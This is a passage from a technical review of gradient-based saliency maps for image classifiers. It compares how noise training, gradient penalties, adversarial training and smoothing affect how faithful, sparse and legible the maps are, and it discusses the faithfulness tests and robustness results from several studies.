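| Starting logit | 4 | 2 |
| Distance to the decision boundary | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Steps needed, each one tenth of the gradient | 0.001 | 2.6 |

The input has to move about 36 times as far before the noise-trained classifier's prediction changes, so the test would rate that classifier's map as much less faithful, even though both maps are exact. If the steps use the gradient at its original size, the gap grows to a factor of about 2,500, because a smaller gradient also produces shorter steps. Nielsen and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled the maps before adding them.

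### Dividing by the random curve

They did try to make the networks comparable by correcting for their different starting accuracies. They repeated the test with a map of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, then divided each accuracy curve by the curve for that random map.

It doesn't correct for resistance to attack, because random noise is a very weak attack. In a linear classifier with n inputs, a random change moves the logit only about 1/√n as far as a change of the same length along the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the random change is about 55 times weaker. A change along the gradient can therefore ruin a network's accuracy at a distance where the random curve is still nearly flat, so dividing by that curve changes little.

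With stronger noise, the division creates a bias in the other direction. Suppose that at some step the real map has reduced both networks' accuracy to 42%, while the random map has reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 60% and left the noise-trained network's at 70%. The normalised scores are then 0.70 for the ordinary network and 0.60 for the noise-trained one, so the noise-trained network appears to have the more faithful map only because it has learned to cope with random noise.

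No network was consistently more faithful, but the two biases have opposite signs and unknown sizes, so the maps may have been about equally faithful or the biases may have hidden a difference. The Bayesian network's success is also uncertain, because it had the lowest accuracy on all four data sets. More of its images may therefore have been near a decision boundary, where a small change to the image is enough to change the prediction. The test is more informative when it compares different methods on the same network, because the network's robustness is then the same for every map.

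### Adding the same function to every logit

Another problem affects any map drawn from a single logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that such a map can change completely while the network's predictions stay the same. Let fᵢ be the logit of class i, and add the same function of the input, h(x), to every logit. Then

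new probability of class i = exp(fᵢ + h) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + h) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

new map of class i = ∇fᵢ + ∇h

The factor exp(h) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so every probability is unchanged. But ∇h can be anything. If h is 1,000 times the value of the top left pixel, that pixel will dominate the map of every class, although adding h changes no decision.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) modified VGG19, a standard image classifier, so that all its logits depended strongly on the top left corner of the last pooling layer. Maps drawn from the logits then highlighted the top left corner of the picture, while maps drawn from the probabilities did not change.

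Training noise doesn't remove this freedom at any noise level, because the same cancellation happens at every noisy copy of the input. The noise can still affect h indirectly, because the same weights produce h and the differences between logits. For example, if noise shrinks leftover weights in an early layer, their contribution to every logit shrinks too. This may be why the logit maps of noise-trained networks look clean in practice, although training with noise doesn't guarantee clean logit maps.

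SmoothGrad doesn't solve the problem either, because it averages ∇h over noisy copies of the input along with the rest of the gradient. If h is linear, ∇h is constant, so averaging doesn't change it.

The gradient of the log probability doesn't depend on ∇h, because it equals ∇fᵢ minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients, and ∇h cancels in the subtraction. But when a prediction is confident, ∇fᵢ and the weighted average are almost equal, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small irregularities can then dominate the difference. Subtracting the unweighted average over all classes also cancels ∇h and avoids this problem. The correction for DNA sequences is similar, since it subtracts the mean of the four entries at each position.

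The choice of output also affects the tests. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend scoring deletion by the change in probability or accuracy, because a change in the logit would include the change in h. Nielsen and colleagues scored their tests by accuracy. A logit map can fail such a test even when it describes the logit correctly, if the network has a large h.

### Tests that allow for robustness

Srinivas and Fleuret also compared maps from different networks. They trained ResNet-18 networks, including an ordinary one and one with a gradient penalty, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They then used each network's maps to choose which pixels to delete from the images. The ordinary network classified all the altered images, so differences in robustness between the networks could not favour any map. They deleted the pixels a map ranked least important first, so accuracy should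 stay high if the map is good.

The maps from the network with the gradient penalty did better on this test than the ordinary network's gradient. This result is evidence that cleaner maps contain useful information, but it can't show that they are faithful to the network that produced them. A map from one network describes another network only as far as the two rely on the same pixels. The ordinary network's gradient correctly gives the effect of a tiny change to the input, and it did badly partly because the test replaces whole pixels.

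Another way around the problem is to train new networks on the altered images. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) trained one network on only the pixels that were brightest in the gradient map and another on only the dimmest. They subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's, so a positive result means that the bright pixels are more useful for telling the classes apart. The result was consistently positive for adversarially trained networks on four image sets. For ordinary networks, it was positive on images of house numbers, but the gradients failed badly on some other sets.

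Shah and colleagues also made pictures with a digit in one half, top or bottom at random, and an uninformative square in the other. An ordinary network's gradient highlighted both halves, while an adversarially trained network's highlighted only the digit. They explain that the ordinary gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images. It is therefore a poor guide to the evidence in a given picture, though it may still correctly show that the network would respond to a change in the uninformative half.

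Retraining shows whether the bright pixels carry information about the class, but the original network may not have used that information. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, add that the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the class. For example, if a map traces the outline of a bird, deleting the bird leaves a hole with the same outline.

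Their own test avoids this by dividing each image into 16 fixed patches and deleting one at a time. They rank the patches by how much each deletion lowers the logit, then compare that ranking with the map's. Only the order of the patches within an image matters, so multiplying all of a network's logits by the same number doesn't change its score. Before the test, they fine-tune the network on images, half of which have a random patch missing, so that the test images resemble its training data. On a standard ResNet-50, adding SmoothGrad lowered the score of every method they combined it with.

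This is probably the most suitable of these tests for comparing a noise-trained network with an ordinary one, but the fine-tuning would have to include noise too, or it might undo part of the original training. The test would also need to use something other than a single logit, because h affects both the map and the measured drop. Hesse and colleagues found that maps drawn from logits scored better than maps drawn from probabilities, but their test measures drops in logits, which may give the logit maps an advantage.

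None of these three studies included a network trained with Gaussian noise. The best evidence that noise improves a map's accuracy is still the protein experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who knew which letters determined the class. For images, the closest recent measurements concern adversarial training. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* used ROAD, a version of the deletion test that fills in missing pixels from their neighbours. The test used 1,000 images from each data set, all correctly classified by every network. Higher scores are better.

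| Data set | Raw gradient: ordinary | Raw gradient: adversarial | Integrated gradients: ordinary | Integrated gradients: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The raw gradient's score improved on only one of the three sets, although people in the same study rated the adversarially trained networks' maps as much more informative and trustworthy. The scores are not fully comparable, because networks can differ in how they respond to filled-in pixels. Even so, they give little reason to think that a large gain in clarity brings an equally large gain in faithfulness.

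*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures a map's infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that the map predicts and the change that occurs. As the noise in SmoothGrad increased from 0.1 to 2.0 on handwritten digits, the maps became steadily more stable, but they became more accurate only up to a point, with infidelity falling at first and then rising. Maps of an adversarially trained network had lower infidelity than maps of an ordinary one for every method, but this comparison again does not separate the quality of the map from the steepness of the network. Halving all of a network's outputs and its map cuts infidelity to a quarter without making the map any better.

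## Gradient penalties and adversarial training compared with noise

In two direct comparisons, adversarial training gave clearer maps than noise did. Adebayo and colleagues measured the difference on protein sequences, and *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* showed it in maps for ten ImageNet classes. Noise training and adversarial training both alter the network's inputs, but noise changes them at random, while adversarial training uses the gradient to choose the most harmful change. The two methods therefore penalise different kinds of gradient.

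### Random changes and worst-case changes

Inside one linear region of a ReLU network, changing the input by δ changes the output by exactly g·δ, where g is the input gradient. If δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the squared change in output averages σ²|g|², which is the penalty from Bishop's calculation.

In adversarial training, the attacker can usually change each pixel value by at most ε. The most harmful change moves every value by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its derivative, so the output moves by

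ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

For example, the gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have a squared length of 1, so noise penalises them equally. The absolute values of their entries add up to 1 for the first and 2 for the second, so the attack moves the output twice as far for the second gradient.

The two penalties also affect small derivatives differently. The slope of σ²g² is 2σ²g, which approaches zero as g does, so noise shrinks a small derivative without removing it. The slope of ε|g| has size ε for any nonzero g, however small, so this penalty can reduce a weak derivative to zero. Suppose the error alone is (g − 0.1)², so that the best value of g is 0.1. Adding 0.5g² moves the best value to 0.067, and adding 0.5|g| moves it to exactly 0. If the best value is initially 1, the same penalties move it to 0.67 and 0.75. The absolute-value penalty therefore removes the weak derivative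 while shrinking the strong one less than the squared penalty does, which makes the map sparse.

Adversarial training favours sparse maps more than noise does when the attacker has a separate limit for each pixel. If the limit ε instead applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the worst change points along the gradient and moves the output by ε|g|. This amount depends only on the gradient's length, so adversarial training then favours sparse maps no more than noise does.

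An adversarial attack that changes the input along the gradient also moves the output about √n times as far as random noise of the same length, where n is the number of input values. For a 224-by-224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the factor is about 388.

For an attack with a limit per pixel, the advantage over noise with σ = ε is

R = (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)/|g|

R is 388 if all the derivatives have the same size, and 1 if only one is nonzero. For a map of Gaussian static, it is about 310. For such a map, an attack that changes each value by 1/255, too little to see, would move the output as far as noise with σ of about 1.2 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Noise that strong would hide the picture and move the input far outside its linear region, where these formulas no longer hold.

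### Penalising the gradient directly

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, added a gradient penalty to the training error instead of training with noise or adversarial examples. They worried that SmoothGrad and similar methods might hide a network's real sensitivity to background pixels, and they wanted to remove that sensitivity.

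Two main versions of the gradient penalty have been tried. Drucker and Le Cun's version penalises the squared gradient of the training error. The other penalises the gradient of a measure of certainty, the cross-entropy between the network's prediction and equal probabilities for all classes. With two classes, each penalty is the squared gradient of the logit multiplied by a weight. If p is the probability the network gives the correct class, the weights are (1 − p)² for the first penalty and (p − ½)² for the second, ignoring constant factors. The corresponding weight for weak noise is p(1 − p).

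| Probability of the correct class | Weak noise | Penalty on the training error's gradient | Penalty on the certainty's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.24 |

The certainty penalty is strongest on confident predictions, the ones people usually draw maps for. Drucker and Le Cun's penalty almost disappears on these predictions, shrinking even faster than the penalty from weak noise as confidence rises. Yet both penalties gave maps that looked smoother and made more sense as explanations on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters in various fonts. This suggests that much of the effect on a confident image's map comes indirectly, through the weights it shares with other images. The certainty penalty sometimes made training unstable. Too strong a penalty of either kind harmed the network, as in the excessive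 regime that Srinivas and colleagues measured.

In Ross and Doshi-Velez's study, adversarial training made the maps only slightly clearer, much less than the gradient penalties did. That conflicts with most later results, probably because they used a weak form of adversarial training. Their attacks took a single step, while later studies typically use many, and clean images made up half of the training error. Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the maps by eye and say they can't make quantitative claims about the comparison.

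They also ran a pilot experiment in which 11 people judged attacked images rather than sensitivity maps. Each person saw 30 pictures of digits, altered until a network misclassified them as a chosen target digit, and named the two labels a reasonable classifier would most likely give. This resembles the image-generation test that Kaur and colleagues used, since the attack follows the network's gradient towards the target.

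| | Ordinary network | Network with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: people chose the target first | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| Handwritten digits: mistake counted as reasonable | 26.0% | 41.8% |
| House numbers: people chose the target first | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| House numbers: mistake counted as reasonable | 63.3% | 81.5% |

The p-values for the differences in reasonable mistakes were 0.07 and 0.08, so the differences could be due to chance. A mistake also counted as reasonable if the person couldn't recognise any digit in the picture, so an attack could score well simply by ruining the image. The rise from 2.0% to 16.4% is better evidence, because people had to see the target digit. The experiment included no adversarially trained network, so it doesn't show which method gives more legible gradients.

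### Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels

Smilkov and colleagues also suggested penalising differences between neighbouring pixels in the map. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) tested a form of this penalty in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. They call any penalty on a map an attribution prior, because it encodes a belief about what the map should look like.

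Erion and colleagues applied the penalty to expected gradients, their variant of integrated gradients. This method averages over baselines drawn at random from the training images instead of using one fixed baseline, such as a black image. The penalty adds up the absolute differences between each pixel's value in the map and those of its neighbours. They first divided the map by its standard deviation, because otherwise the network could have reduced the penalty by shrinking the whole map without changing its pattern.

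The penalty strength was chosen to give the smoothest maps while keeping accuracy within 10% of an ordinary network's. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93% to 85%, averaged over five networks. The maps became smoother and seemed to concentrate more on the object. Smoother maps are weak evidence that the networks had changed, because the penalty directly encourages smoothness. Tests on images with added Gaussian noise gave better evidence. At high noise levels, the penalised networks were more than twice as accurate as ordinary ones, although they had never trained on noise. Applying the same penalty to raw gradients did not produce this improvement. With a weaker penalty, accuracy on clean images was 92.5%, but the gain on noisy images was modest and about the same for both kinds of map.

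The penalty assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar importance, which is questionable at the sharp edges of objects in photographs. In another experiment, Erion and colleagues predicted how leukaemia patients' cells would respond to drugs, and used a network of known gene interactions to penalise differences in importance between interacting genes. Predictions improved (p = 0.002), but a randomised version of the network gave no significant improvement (p = 0.23). An attribution prior can therefore add information if the relationships it assumes are true. The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that the assumption about neighbouring pixels is often false, at least at the stronger setting.

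### Computing costs

Training with noise takes almost no longer than ordinary training. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that each batch took slightly more than twice as long with their gradient penalty as with ordinary training. The penalty also required calculations that used more memory and that some software didn't support. Their one-step adversarial training took about three times as long as ordinary training.

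Multi-step attacks take more compute because each step adds a forward and backward pass through the network. *SAM* used 7 steps in training, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* used 20 or 40. The last two figures in the table are counts of passes, not measured times.

| Training method | Approximate cost relative to noise |
|---|---|
| Noise | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | slightly over 2 |
| Adversarial, 1 step | 3 |
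| Adversarial, 7 steps | 8 |
| Adversarial, 40 steps | 41 |

How much computation an attribution prior needs depends on the map. Ordinary integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per image. Erion and colleagues used only one baseline per image at each training step and relied on the randomness averaging out over many steps. This made their method about as fast as a plain gradient penalty. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that training ResNet-50 with Erion and colleagues' method and 32 baselines took about 130 times as long and used about 3.5 times as much memory as training with the paper's own single-gradient method.

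### A theorem about sparse maps

The argument that worst-case changes favour sparse gradients assumed a linear network. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended it to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes.

The training objective has three parts: the ordinary error, ε times a penalty for how steeply an attacker with limit ε could push the output towards the wrong class, and weight decay. The first two parts together are exactly adversarial training if the error is the absolute difference between output and target, and are closely related to it if the error is cross-entropy.

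The theorem describes what happens as the number of training examples and hidden units grows without limit while ε and the weight decay shrink towards zero. Weight decay has to shrink in proportion to ε, and ε can't shrink too fast. One permitted choice is ε = n^(−1/3) for n examples, with n hidden units. The trained networks then approach a function with the lowest possible average error (strictly, some infinite sequence of them does). Among all functions with that error, it has the smallest value of

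average of (|∂f/∂x₁| + |∂f/∂x₂| + …) + α × complexity

The average is over the data, α is the ratio of the weight decay coefficient to ε, and complexity is the smallest weight decay penalty of any network of this kind that represents the function. In the limit, the attack only affects the choice between equally good classifiers, favouring those with a small sum of absolute derivatives.

Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane, where both classes are equally likely inside a central square, so no boundary through the square is better than another. Ordinary training produced a boundary that wound between individual training points, while adversarial training and their own objective produced one with stretches parallel to the axes, where only one of the two inputs matters. When they limited the overall length of the adversarial perturbation instead of the change in each coordinate,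 the boundary in the square was roughly diagonal, so both inputs mattered.

The theorem explains less about ordinary practice than this picture suggests. It assumes that the data have positive density everywhere in the input region. Under that assumption, two different functions can't tie for the lowest cross-entropy, however spread out their gradients are, because cross-entropy is strictly convex in the logit and their average would have a lower error. Ties can occur with the absolute error, but only where the two classes are equally likely. Photographs probably do allow many ties, between networks whose outputs change differently off the data manifold, but the assumption of positive density rules out such data. The theorem therefore supports the general idea but doesn't cover the case that matters most for sensitivity maps. Lunk and colleagues note that it doesn't cover deep networks or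 the original form of adversarial training.

Their experiments go further than the proof. They measured sparsity with the Hoyer index, which for n input values is

(√n − R)/(√n − 1)

where R is the ratio from above that gives the attacker's advantage over noise. The index is 0 if all derivatives have the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero. For networks with 4,096 hidden units that distinguished frogs from ships in CIFAR-10 pictures, it was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. Adversarial training raised it to 0.20 and their own objective to 0.22.

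These values are low. A map of Gaussian static would score about 0.21, so the adversarially trained networks' maps were no sparser than static on this measure. The index also doesn't depend on where the bright pixels are, so an outline and speckle can get the same score. In deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, stronger attacks during training made the maps sparser, although few derivatives were exactly zero.

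When the attack's length was limited, the index fell slightly as the attacks grew stronger. Noise also penalises the gradient's length, so it shouldn't make maps much sparser either, though Lunk and colleagues did not train a network with noise. A map can be legible without being sparser. The adversarially trained ImageNet networks in *SAM* were trained on attacks of limited length, and their raw gradients still showed the outline of a goblet that was invisible in the ordinary networks' maps.

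### Adding smoothing to adversarial training

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* tested whether blurring inside the network could improve on adversarial training alone. After the first block of layers, a fixed Gaussian filter blurs each channel of the activations over a 3-by-3 window. A learned layer mixes the blurred channels, and the network adds the result to the original activations. Because the blur is part of the classifier, the sensitivity map is still the raw gradient of the function that makes the predictions.

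The table compares the sparsity and output instability of the raw gradient under the three kinds of training. Sparsity is the Gini index, on which Gaussian static would score about 0.41. Output instability is the relative change in the map divided by the change in the logits, at its largest among nearby images with the same predicted class, so lower is better.

| Data set and training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Output instability |
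|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with smoothing | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with smoothing | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
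| ImageNette, adversarial with smoothing | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets, and more stable when the image contained noise. But it increased output instability, which the paper presents as a trade-off. Smoothing removed about two-thirds of that increase on Fashion-MNIST and four-fifths on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper gives the smoothed network's instability as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another. The ordinary network's value is 4.25, so it is unclear which network was more stable.

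The trade-off may come partly from the measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. Adversarial training makes a network's logits steadier, so it can worsen the score even when the map changes less. Suppose a small change to the image alters an ordinary network's map by 20% and its logits by 2, giving a score of 0.1. An adversarially trained network whose map changes by 10% and whose logits change by 0.5 scores 0.2, which is twice as bad. The measure also divides each pixel's change by its value in the map, so the many near-zero values in a sparse map can inflate the result.

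Smoothing had mixed effects on faithfulness as measured by the ROAD deletion test. Compared with adversarial training alone, it raised the raw gradient's score by 0.02 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNette. With integrated gradients, the score fell slightly on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette and stayed the same on CIFAR-10.

The 65 graduate students who rated the maps showed a clearer preference. They scored each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

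| Training | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Participants often described the adversarially trained networks' maps as sharp but incomplete, which is consistent with a penalty that removes weak derivatives. More worryingly, they rated these networks as more trustworthy than the ordinary ones because the maps looked better. The images came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained networks make about twice as many mistakes.

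### SmoothGrad on robust networks

SmoothGrad's settings matter less after adversarial training. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen compared maps made with 50 noisy copies of an image to maps made with 100 to 800. The maps were almost identical for adversarially trained networks but changed more for ordinary ones. In one example, the difference between the maps made with 50 and 800 copies was over five times as large for the ordinary network. Changing the noise level also affected the adversarially trained networks' maps less. For GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the rank correlation between maps made at different noise levels was 2.5 times as high after adversarial training as before.

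This stability did not reliably extend to methods that cover whole regions of the image, perhaps because the networks had learned to resist changes to individual pixels but not to patches. It also came with a large drop in accuracy, from 68.9% to 50.9% for GoogLeNet and from 75.6% to 56.3% for ResNet-50.

Bansal and colleagues also found a risk in cleaning a map after training. As they averaged over more noisy copies, the structural similarity between the ordinary network's SmoothGrad map and the robust network's raw gradient rose to as much as 1.4 times its value before averaging. Someone who saw only the smoothed map could wrongly conclude that the ordinary network ignores the pixel-level patterns an attacker would exploit. A clean raw gradient is better evidence of robustness, since it at least describes how the network responds to tiny changes.

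### Whether clear gradients make a network robust

Robust training tends to give legible gradients, so researchers have also asked whether training for legible gradients makes a network robust. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) added a term to the training objective that directly rewards perceptually aligned gradients. On several data sets and network designs, the resulting classifiers resisted attacks significantly better, and those with more closely aligned gradients tended to be more robust. Adding the term to existing forms of adversarial training also improved them. Similarly, Erion and colleagues' networks became more accurate on noisy images after training only for smooth maps.

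A linear classifier shows why this can work. The distance from an input to the decision boundary is the logit divided by the gradient's length. If the classifier has no constant term, the distance for a given input depends only on the gradient's direction. In the earlier two-feature example, the ordinary gradient (2, 200) points almost entirely along the faint speckle, and a typical input lies 0.02 from the boundary. If training made the gradient point only along the broad patch, that distance would rise to 1. A perturbation would then have to be 50 times as large to change the classifier's decision, but accuracy would fall from 92% to 84%.

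Aligned gradients don't guarantee robustness, however. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change all the maps without changing any prediction. A suitable function could make a fragile network's gradient look clearly like a dog while leaving the network just as easy to fool. Using probabilities in the training term rules out this trick, but the term still controls the gradient only at the training images, as a gradient penalty does. Ganz and colleagues' experiments show that training doesn't usually produce networks that have aligned gradients but are easy to fool, so the link between clear gradients and robustness depends on how networks learn as well as on the gradients.
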